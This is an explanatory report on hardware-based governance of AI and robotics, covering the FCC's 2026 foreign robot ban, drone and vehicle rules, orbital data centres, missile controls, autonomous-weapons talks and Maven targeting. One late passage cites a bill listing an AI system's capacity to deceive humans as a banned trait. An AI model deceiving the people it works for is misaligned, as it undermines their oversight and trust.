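Chip rules do little to control a finished AI model that can run on a gaming graphics card. Governments can still regulate the machines such a model uses to perceive and act, and in the past two years the United States has restricted foreign drones, robots and car software. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, announced the broadest of these measures, a ban on importing new foreign-made robots. The ban's stated aims are to prevent spying and sabotage and to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers; any effect on AI development is indirect.

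### How a telecoms regulator banned robots

Most electronic devices need an FCC authorisation before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the FCC also keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk, and nothing on the list can get a new authorisation. The first entries covered equipment from Chinese companies such as Huawei. The FCC can't add to the list on its own initiative, but it must act when national security agencies make a formal determination. According to the FCC's public notice (2026), a group of agencies convened by the White House sent its determination on robots on 27 July. The FCC listed them the next day, without a vote in Congress.

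News reports described a ban on humanoids and robot dogs, but the definition is much wider. As Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) sets out, a covered robot

- moves on the ground
- operates at a distance from a human, following commands or sensor data
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station
- contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote operation.

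Robot vacuums and lawn mowers are covered if they meet the FCC's definition of an advanced robotic device, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). In August the FCC added that warehouse vehicles that follow fixed paths may also be covered. A Bluetooth link is fast enough to count under the definition. The definition mentions AI model parameters as one kind of software, but a robot can meet it without any AI. It excludes connected road vehicles, trains, aircraft, underwater vehicles, regulated medical devices and stationary industrial arms.

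A robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and more than 65% of its parts, by cost, are American. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the required share rises to 75% in 2029. The maker's nationality does not matter, and parts from allied countries count as foreign. If an American company assembles a robot in Ohio from $10,000 worth of parts, a $4,000 set of Japanese motors makes it foreign.

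This test may have a large loophole. The FCC borrowed the test from a purchasing rule that waives the parts requirement for commercial off-the-shelf goods, as Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* points out. If the waiver applies here, a company could assemble robot vacuums in the United States entirely from Chinese parts and still qualify. But according to K&L Gates' summary of the FCC's guidance, a robot qualifies only if it meets the 65% share.

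### What stays legal

The ban applies to new models. Shops may still import and sell models that the FCC had already authorised, and owners may keep using their robots, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The ban doesn't affect purchases by federal agencies either. By contrast, a defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to China, Russia or Iran, but would not restrict commercial sales (Chen, 2026, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*).

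The FCC's rules also forbid most changes to listed equipment, so even a security patch for an older robot would have been illegal. On the day of the listing, the FCC waived this rule for software and firmware updates until at least January 2029. The waiver doesn't cover hardware changes.

A new foreign model can enter the US market only with a "Conditional Approval" from the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department. Applicants must say where they designed the robot and its software, how many people they will hire in the United States, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest. The FCC (2026) announced the first approvals on 9 September, for four models from Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of garden machinery.

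Researchers may soon have less access to foreign robots too. K&L Gates reports a proposal to let a company import only 40 foreign robots for research and development, down from 4,000.

### China's lead and Beijing's response

China accounted for about 85% of the humanoid robots deployed worldwide in 2025, according to a Barclays estimate in ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The research firm Omdia puts total shipments that year at around 15,000. The Chinese companies Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000, while American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

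The ban therefore protects a very small American industry from a much larger Chinese one. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, told the Associated Press that the ban would shield American developers from price competition but would not materially slow China's humanoid industry, which has a large manufacturing base at home and other export markets. Unitree launched a humanoid in Europe six days before the ban, according to Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list*.

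The ban could also hinder American research. In June 2026, Nvidia presented a reference design for humanoid robots that uses a Unitree body and is meant as a starting point for other developers.

China's commerce ministry objected that the rule discriminates against Chinese companies while pretending to treat all countries alike (CCPIT's *China opposes US over import ban* (2026)). Given the market shares, that fairly describes the effect on humanoids, though Swedish makers of garden robots also need permission.

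On 5 August, China retaliated against this and several other American measures. It now reviews exports of drones, their key components and related technology case by case (Wu and Leung, 2026, *‘No choice but to take necessary countermeasures’*). It also barred a testing company that had worked with the FCC from doing business in China, and banned dealings with six other American entities. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) called the response restrained and threatened further measures if the United States added restrictions. The announced measures did not single out robot parts, where China has more leverage.

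### Drones, cars and lidar

The robot ban follows a similar one on drones. In December 2025, the FCC listed all foreign-made drones and eight categories of "critical components", including sensors, cameras, motors and batteries. The drone ban therefore covers a foreign drone camera even if it is sold separately, whereas a foreign camera for a ground robot matters only as part of the robot's total cost.

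The drone rule has changed repeatedly. Drones that the Pentagon had already vetted and those with enough American content were at first exempt until January 2027, according to a July notice from the FCC (2026). They are now exempt until January 2028. Toy drones are exempt too. By September, 18 companies had Conditional Approvals for drones or drone equipment. The *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026) noted in March that the first of these approvals were due to expire at the end of 2026. Since July, they have had no end date as long as the company keeps to its plan for moving production to the United States.

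DJI, the Chinese company that dominated the American market, has no such approval and is suing. It disclosed in April that the FCC had blocked 25 products it planned to launch in 2026 and revoked the authorisations of 14 existing ones. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States have fallen by 60–70% from a year earlier, according to customs data that Tom's Hardware cites. Because the rule mainly covers new models, tariffs or nervous retailers may explain part of the fall. Older models could also lose their protection under a proposal, described by Pillsbury, to stop imports of "military-grade" foreign drones that the FCC had previously approved.

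The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 is narrower. It covers the hardware and software that connect a car to outside networks, and the software that drives an automated car. It bans them only if they have a link to China or Russia, so a German or Korean supplier is unaffected. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control can't sell new connected cars in the United States, wherever they build them. The robot ban took effect immediately, but this rule gives manufacturers time to find other suppliers by starting the software ban with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030.

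The vehicle rule covers only vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, and the robot ban excludes connected vehicles of any weight. A heavier self-driving Chinese lorry therefore falls outside both, although the Commerce Department has said it will deal with commercial vehicles separately.

Lidar is subject to fewer controls, even though Chinese companies make most of the lidar units in cars. The vehicle rule doesn't cover the sensors, on the reasoning that a lidar unit with no outside connection can't easily send data anywhere. The Pentagon has put Hesai, the leading Chinese maker, on its list of companies with ties to China's military. A defence law bars the Pentagon from buying or using Chinese lidar from June 2026, but private buyers can still use it. The company in Ohio could put a $3,000 Chinese lidar unit in its robot and still meet the 65% test if all the other parts were American.

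| Product | What the rule covers | What makes it illegal | Existing units | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Networked ground robots over 4.4 pounds | Foreign assembly, or too few American parts | Authorised models stay on sale | Few American humanoids |
| Drones | Drones and eight categories of components | Foreign production, with exceptions | Most authorised models stay on sale, but the FCC has revoked some | Several American makers, mostly serving police, armed forces and businesses |
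| Connected cars | Connection systems and automated-driving software | A link to China or Russia | Earlier model years are exempt | Many suppliers in allied countries |
| Lidar | Purchases and use by the Defense Department | A Chinese maker | Private owners are unaffected | American lidar, or cameras and radar for some tasks |

### Spying, sabotage and dependence

The FCC's documents combine three concerns about foreign robots, each of which would justify a somewhat different rule. The robots' sensors could collect data on Americans, an attacker could take control of the robots, and the United States could come to rely on a supplier that might cut it off.

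K&L Gates lists the security incidents that government agencies cited. A flaw disclosed in early 2026 gave outsiders access to the cameras, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000. An exploit published in September 2025 let an attacker take over Unitree robots by Bluetooth and could spread to other robots nearby. Unitree's Go1 robot dog had a backdoor in its firmware that connected it to a server in China. Wireless Estimator reports that robots with this backdoor were running on the networks of MIT, Princeton and other universities.

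These incidents show that the robots had poor security, but not that the Chinese government exploited it. The faults were all in the robots' software or network connections, while the ban depends on where the maker builds the robot and what its parts cost. Sidley notes that foreign design and development no longer matter to the definition. An American factory could therefore build a robot mostly from American parts, install software written in Hangzhou and stay outside the ban.

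The definition better suits the third worry, that foreign factories might stop deliveries, because it is based on where the factories are. But the rule leaves out stationary industrial arms, on which American manufacturers depend heavily. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, warned the Commerce Department that cheap Chinese models were competing with those from the traditional suppliers, Germany and Japan, and could create a strategic dependence.

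Some in the industry suspect that the FCC's restrictions on foreign robots are meant to protect the American market, according to IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*. Supporters describe a similar purpose and approve of it, as in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*, which welcomes "a protected commercial market" in which American companies can compete. The approval process also includes questions about hiring and factory space, which suggests that industrial policy is a large part of the purpose.

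Four years of chip controls seem more consequential than the robot listing, though Sidley calls the listing the most consequential measure yet aimed at the hardware layer of AI. Developers of language models can ignore the robot ban, and developers of robot software mainly lose a cheap robot to test their software on.

However, robots can matter to AI development as a source of training data. A witness told Congress that China runs some of the world's largest warehouses of robots that only collect data, for up to 17 hours a day (House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony* (2026)). An American import ban doesn't remove robots from those warehouses, and it may slow similar work in the United States, at least until American robots are cheap enough to replace the Chinese ones.

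### Machine-safety law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is meant to keep machines from injuring people. The maker has to identify the hazards, design the machine to reduce them, document this and declare that the product complies. The requirements don't depend on where a robot comes from, so they are the same for a Chinese humanoid as for a German one.

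The regulation also deals with AI directly, but only where safety depends on it. If a machine-learning system whose behaviour can change performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot before it hits someone, an independent body must assess it. Makers must also protect safety-related software against accidental or deliberate corruption.

Rules like these would catch a robot that falls on children or ignores its emergency stop. The American ban would not if the robot were made in the United States. But a safety assessment is unlikely to find a communication channel that the maker has deliberately hidden, and it does not reduce dependence on one country. A government that wants to address all of these risks needs more than one kind of rule.

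### Do robots have a bottleneck?

Companies in many countries make finished robots, but China makes roughly nine tenths of the world's supply of rare-earth magnets. The strongest compact motors use these magnets, and a humanoid needs dozens of actuators, the units of motor and gears that move its joints. According to The Next Web's *China threatens ‘resolute’ retaliation over the US robot ban* (2026), the United States can barely build a competitive robot without Chinese parts. Fox News' *Could the next Chinese threat walk into your kitchen*, an opinion piece that supports restrictions, also concedes that motors and magnets are a weak point.

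China has already shown how export controls on materials might constrain robot makers. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Elon Musk said the resulting shortage had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot.

Magnets would still be a poor way to control who builds robots. If a humanoid needs about 3 kilograms of them, the 15,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 used about 45 tonnes, out of a world output of well over 100,000 tonnes. Cars, wind turbines and household appliances use the rest. A country could seriously damage another's industry by cutting off all magnet exports, but to stop only robot makers, it would have to identify their tiny share of a huge legal trade. Motors without rare earths also exist, though they are usually heavier for the same force.

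On-board computers are more like AI chips, and here the United States has the leverage. Many robots, including research versions of Unitree's, carry Nvidia's Jetson computers. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, released in 2025, has a total processing performance of about 4,100, below the limit of 4,800 for chips not designed for data centres. The US government could lower that limit for robots. But a robot needs only one such computer, Chinese companies make alternatives, and the compute needed to run a model of a given ability keeps falling. A robot with a good connection can also send difficult calculations to a distant data centre.

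Each side depends on the other for a part, but neither part is as hard to replace as an EUV machine. The American ban adds to the pressure on American robot makers, who must cut their use of Chinese parts to get above 65% while their Chinese competitors can keep buying the cheapest ones.

### Governing the body, the chip or the updates

To prevent spying and sabotage, regulating a robot's software updates looks better than regulating its body, because whoever controls the updates can change what the robot does long after customs has inspected it. A rule could require a trusted company to check and sign each update, let owners keep camera data on their own network, and require makers to fix security holes quickly. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose the last of these duties on makers of most connected products from December 2027.

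The connected-vehicle rule already takes part of this approach by restricting software according to who wrote it. The robot ban is closer to the opposite, since it stops new hardware at the border but lets Chinese makers keep updating robots that Americans already own. The FCC had little choice, because unpatched robots would stay vulnerable to known attacks. But updates would also be the easiest way for a hostile foreign maker to compromise those robots.

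Software rules are harder to enforce than import bans. Customs officers can recognise a robot and refuse it, but checking an update means examining a lot of code, and even skilled examiners miss problems. Makers may also send updates weekly. A regulator could limit the work by testing only robots used in sensitive places, such as power stations and military suppliers, and leaving robot vacuum cleaners to ordinary consumer law.

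If the robot's chip supports attestation, its owner can confirm that the robot runs the software version the examiners approved, which a rule about the country of assembly can't establish. The FCC has also begun to regulate components. An order of July 2026 prohibits new devices that contain logic-bearing parts, such as processors, from companies named on the Covered List, and a further proposal would make some manufacturers disclose lists of their hardware and software components. K&L Gates describes the order as closing a loophole that let a banned company sell its parts inside someone else's product. The order doesn't affect Chinese robot makers that are on the list only because of where they build their robots.

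## Case reports: satellites and weapons systems

Security rules for robots are only a few years old, but governments have licensed satellites and missiles for decades. Officials based most of the licensing rules on features they could measure from outside, such as a rocket's range or a telescope's width. This approach works less well for a satellite full of AI chips or a weapon whose behaviour depends on its software.

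### Launch, radio and camera licences

An American company that wants to sell satellite images needs permission from at least three agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the launch, mainly to protect people and property from the rocket. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) assigns radio frequencies and checks the plan for disposing of the satellite. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) licenses the satellite's imaging system.

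Since 2020, NOAA has set the conditions for each satellite by comparing its images with those already available. A company faces the lightest conditions if sources outside US control offer much the same images, and the strictest if no one else does. The threshold changes with the market, so officials don't have to keep rewriting it as they did the computer limits of the 1990s.

The NOAA licence covers taking and distributing satellite images, but not a customer's analysis of them. A company that buys images from someone else and uses AI to count aircraft at a thousand airfields doesn't need one.

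### When every satellite was a munition

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after take-off. American manufacturers helped Chinese engineers investigate this and other launch failures. A congressional committee later concluded that the advice could improve China's missiles, which use much of the same technology as satellite launchers. Congress responded by moving all commercial satellites and their parts to the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and warships, from March 1999.

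The munitions rules still apply to a part after it is built into a larger product. A European satellite with one listed American component needed US permission for export, however little the component cost. Manufacturers could avoid this by using no American parts, and the European company Thales Alenia Space advertised such satellites, some of which flew on Chinese rockets. The satellites turned out to contain some controlled American components. Thales dropped the product line in 2013, the same year that an American supplier, Aeroflex, paid $8 million to settle export charges.

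According to the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group that campaigned for looser rules, the US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from an average of about 63% in the three years before the change to about 42% in the years after it. A 2007 survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department estimated lost foreign sales at about $2.35 billion between 2003 and 2006, or nearly $600 million a year.

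The rule probably caused only part of that decline. European manufacturers were improving anyway, and demand collapsed after the telecoms crash of 2001. The market was also so small that a few contracts could shift market share. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, each contract is worth about five percentage points. But one product's selling point was that it had no American parts, which is fairly direct evidence that the rule drove some buyers away.

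Officials could not correct the rule because Congress had written it into law. Congress restored the president's power to change it in January 2013, and in 2014 most commercial satellites and parts returned to the Commerce Department's list, though exporting them to China remained banned.

The reformers also had to decide which satellites were still sensitive enough to be munitions. For ordinary cameras they chose the width of the telescope's opening, at first 0.35 metres and since 2017 0.5 metres. Physics ties that width to the smallest detail the camera can resolve:

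detail on the ground ≈ 1.22 × wavelength of light × altitude / width of opening.

A telescope 0.35 metres wide, 500 kilometres up, can resolve details of about 0.96 metres in green light, and one 0.5 metres wide can resolve details of about 0.67 metres. Better software can sharpen the picture somewhat but can't recover much detail that the telescope never captured, so a telescope's width is a more durable measure than a count of training operations.

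The satellite case shows that broad controls can drive buyers to foreign suppliers. Satellite buyers could turn to competent European manufacturers almost at once, while buyers of frontier AI chips have few alternatives. Sellers would therefore probably lose customers more slowly under a broad chip rule, except for any ordinary components it covered, which other countries also make.

### Data centres in orbit

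Companies now want to put AI chips on satellites. In the right orbit, solar panels get almost constant sunlight and produce three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). The companies would also avoid local planning disputes and the queue for a grid connection.

Christensen and Shi (2026), in *To ODC or not to ODC*, list the known plans. The largest are:

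| Project | Country | Planned satellites |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | United States | 1,000,000 |
| Starcloud | United States | 88,000 |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | United States | 51,600 |
| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | United States | 20,000 |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab (Three-Body) | China | 2,800 |

Very little space-based AI computing exists yet. Starcloud has launched one 60-kilogram test satellite with a single H100 chip, and the Atlantic Council credits the company with training the first language model in space, a tiny one, in late 2025. China's Three-Body project has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model on them. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a University of Virginia institute, describes that project as part of a broader Chinese military and intelligence strategy.

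Forethought expects orbital data centres to provide no meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030. Launching a kilogram costs about $1,500, which would have to fall to around $100 for orbital data centres to compete. Broken chips also can't be replaced in orbit, so a satellite fleet might lose 9% of its compute every year. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, is more sceptical, especially about cooling, because satellites can only lose heat by radiating it. Forethought thinks lightweight radiators could solve this but notes that nobody has flown them at the necessary scale.

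The FCC approved SpaceX's application for a million satellites on 25 November 2026. The company had asked for an exemption from deployment deadlines, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency instead set generous deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the fleet by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

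Orbital data centers need approval from the FCC, a telecoms regulator, because satellites use radio. Yet SpaceX's Starmind will send its data mainly by laser, and the FCC's order allows radio only for backup and emergency control, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. The FCC held that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. Christensen and Shi describe a longstanding gap in American law. Congress has not given any agency authority over new kinds of activity in orbit. The Commerce Department has proposed a certificate to fill the gap, but it would be voluntary.

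SpaceX must report to the FCC twice a year. The reports must include how many satellites the company has deployed, how many communicated with Earth and how many it has retired, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). A regulator could not learn from these figures how many chips are in orbit, who rents them or what they compute.

The chip export rules may not apply to these satellites either. US law doesn't treat launching something into space as an export, although transferring a satellite to a Chinese owner can count as one. If SpaceX launched American chips from Texas and rented them to a company in Shanghai, this would therefore seem equivalent to renting out chips in a Texas data centre, which the remote-access rule of November 2026 doesn't restrict. Older controls on space electronics don't cover the chips either, because they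 apply to parts that can survive a radiation dose of about 500,000 rads, whereas Forethought expects a shielded AI chip in a low orbit to receive only about 750 rads in five years.

### Is a chip in orbit harder to inspect?

Inspectors cannot visit a chip after it is launched into space. At data centres on the ground, they could watch the gates and install cameras, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes. An article in the National Law Review raises the problem of verifying compliance at a data centre that nobody can reach. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives countries a reciprocal right to visit each other's bases on the Moon, but not their satellites in Earth orbit.

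JURIST's commentary *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) reports that several regulators privately admit that no inspection or seizure mechanism applies to computing in orbit. That seems to overstate the gap in the law. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. The operator also has offices, staff and ground stations that a court can reach. The problem is more practical than legal when the satellite belongs to a rival state.

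Other parts of inspection become easier. A smuggler can't take chips out of a satellite, so a regulator who has counted them before launch knows where they are from then on. Orbit also gives much of the protection that the sealed case gives in the FlexHEG design, because the owner can't reach the chip with tools. The owner can still attack it through software or build in a weakness before launch, but a licence check or an operation counter would be considerably safer in orbit than in the owner's building.

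Outsiders can estimate a satellite's computing power too. Each Starmind satellite will be 70 to 75 metres long, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, so telescopes should have no trouble finding it. The area of its solar panels limits the power, which limits the chips:

H100-equivalents ≤ panel area × power per square metre / power per H100-equivalent.

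According to Forethought, SpaceX's newest communications satellite has 257 square metres of solar panels, which produce about 50 kilowatts. At the current world average of roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that could run about 70 H100-equivalents, so eleven of these satellites would reach the threshold of the remote-access rule. The estimate would become less certain as chips became more efficient, but it can be made without the owner's cooperation.

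Such a fleet would be better at running models than at training them. Today's laser links between satellites carry at most about 100 gigabits a second over long distances, while an H100's fast links to other chips carry 72 times as much. Google has studied flying satellites in tight clusters to narrow that gap. Until such a design works, few training runs in orbit would be large enough to reach a training-compute threshold.

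Launch is the obvious point at which to control orbital data centres. Forethought considers SpaceX's Starship the only rocket likely to make large ones affordable in the near term, and thinks its competitors are several years behind. The FAA's site approvals currently limit Starship to 145 launches a year, enough for about 0.5 gigawatts of computing (roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents), or about half of SpaceX's Colossus 2. But SpaceX also develops frontier AI models, so a government that relied on controlling launches would depend on a company with a large interest in how that control was used.

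### A missile limit meets the drone

The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from 1987 and now has 35 member countries. It is an informal agreement to restrict exports, with no inspectors. The strictest controls apply to Category I, which includes any complete rocket or uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse such exports except on rare occasions. The founders chose 500 kilograms as the approximate weight of a crude nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as a distance that would matter in a compact region such as the Middle East.

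A system can fly farther with a lighter payload, so members consider what it could do as well as what its maker advertises. A rocket sold as carrying 600 kilograms for 250 kilometres still belongs in Category I if it could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Category II includes systems that can fly 300 kilometres only with a smaller payload, and members can export these much more freely.

The figures below are approximate.

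| System | Payload | Range | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scud-B ballistic missile | 1,000 kg | 300 km | I |
| MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone | 1,700 kg | 1,850 km | I |
| Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone | 50 kg | up to 2,000 km | II |
| Small explosive quadcopter | 2 kg | 10–20 km | Neither |

The threshold put the Reaper in the same category as a ballistic missile, although the drone flies slowly and is meant to return, which makes it a poor vehicle for a surprise nuclear attack. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to several countries after the United States had refused to sell them, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. In September 2025 it went further and began to review sales of large drones in the same way as sales of crewed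 military aircraft.

The Shahed raises the opposite problem. Its payload is a tenth of the limit, but each one costs only a few tens of thousands of dollars, so an army can launch hundreds in a night. Satellite navigation makes a small warhead accurate enough to hit a power station, which once usually took a much larger bomb. Better guidance has weakened the payload threshold much as better training methods weaken a compute threshold. The regime did slow several missile programmes, and its limits still make sense for the nuclear danger they were designed for, but they do little to restrict many of the weapons that armies now use most.

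### Why the talks are about human control

The United Nations describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Range, weight and chips do not distinguish such a weapon from its remote-controlled equivalent. For example, a drone with a camera, a small computer and a warhead might run software that shows the operator a possible target and waits for permission to attack. An overnight software update could make the same drone attack without waiting for permission.

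Many weapons can also operate either under human control or automatically. The Phalanx gun, which warships have carried since about 1980, can fire at incoming missiles automatically because a person would be too slow. Few governments object to this over open sea, but the same autonomy would be far more troubling in a crowded city. Negotiators therefore argue about where and for how long a weapon may operate, what it may target, and whether somebody can stop it.

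The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In 1995, a protocol to the convention banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. The ban depends on what a laser is designed to do, so it allows the lasers that soldiers use to measure distances.

*Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026), written before the convention's review conference of November 2026, reported that the conference would consider what could form the basis of a future instrument. Supporters of a treaty, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous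 weapons*).

States that wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons did not get one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the conference instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will then decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

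Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. The experts must now produce a text by a set date, but any one country can still stop it from becoming law. Supporters could instead agree a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. The main military powers, whose weapons matter most here, would probably not join.

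Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Its Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this doesn't mean a person has to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems.

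### Maven and the war in Iran

Project Maven started in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use software to recognise vehicles and people in drone video. Google dropped out in 2018 after its employees protested. The current system, from the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, flags possible targets and helps officers match them with available weapons. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of CSET, reported that about 20 people in an American army corps could use the system to do the targeting work that had occupied some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

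Maven is mostly software running on general-purpose servers. It fires nothing itself, and the aircraft and missiles used in the strikes can be decades old, so a missile inspector would have no reason to look at it. The American directive's review of autonomous weapons also seems not to apply, because an officer is supposed to approve each target.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released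 its findings by 26 November.

These accounts are partly compatible. If an old record still listed the building as a military site, the software could have displayed that record correctly but worked so fast that people had less time to question it. The pace alone doesn't show how long people spent checking each target. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but if 50 officers were checking targets at any moment, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war. Only the Pentagon knows how many people checked the school, and for how long.

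Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). If a model's developer can't tell how an army used it, an outside regulator won't find out by counting the army's chips. The useful evidence would be the system's records of what it recommended, how old the underlying intelligence was and who approved the strike.

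## Design studies: how wide a hardware rule should reach

Any hardware rule needs a threshold below which owners don't have to register, report or ask permission. Proposals for AI treaties and domestic bans set very different thresholds. One American bill starts at data centres of 20 megawatts, enough for about 16,000 H100s, while a draft treaty starts at just over 16 H100s. A lower threshold leaves fewer places to hide a forbidden training run, but it puts many more people under supervision.

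### What the proposals would cover

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the research institute MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades. Their treaty has three numerical limits:

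- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid training a similar model from scratch, though people could keep using existing models. In the units of the US export rules, the chip limit is a total processing performance of 253,184. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each are right at the limit, and a single server with eight of the newer B200s exceeds it. About 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards would also reach the limit.

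The chip limit matches the training limits fairly well. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need five years to do 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to do 10²². An owner just below the chip limit could therefore secretly complete a run that needs approval, but could hardly complete a banned one alone.

Baker and colleagues consider a much smaller group of owners, those who use thousands of AI chips for several months. They propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, so the scheme could still work if one layer failed. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state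 that picks staff for their loyalty.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains why a treaty might have to cover smaller sites. When large training runs are legal, developers do them in a few big data centres. Once a treaty forbids them, a cheating state has a reason to spread the work over many sites of, say, 5,000 chips each. This is partly why the paper proposes tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres.

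The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, focuses on AI models rather than hardware. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. The only hardware measure in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is the use of export controls to help prevent superintelligence abroad.

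The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models already have. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions another, the capacity to deceive humans. On a plain reading, someone could break the law just by keeping a capable downloaded model on a gaming computer. A rule about abilities can therefore reach more people than even a strict hardware rule.

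Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

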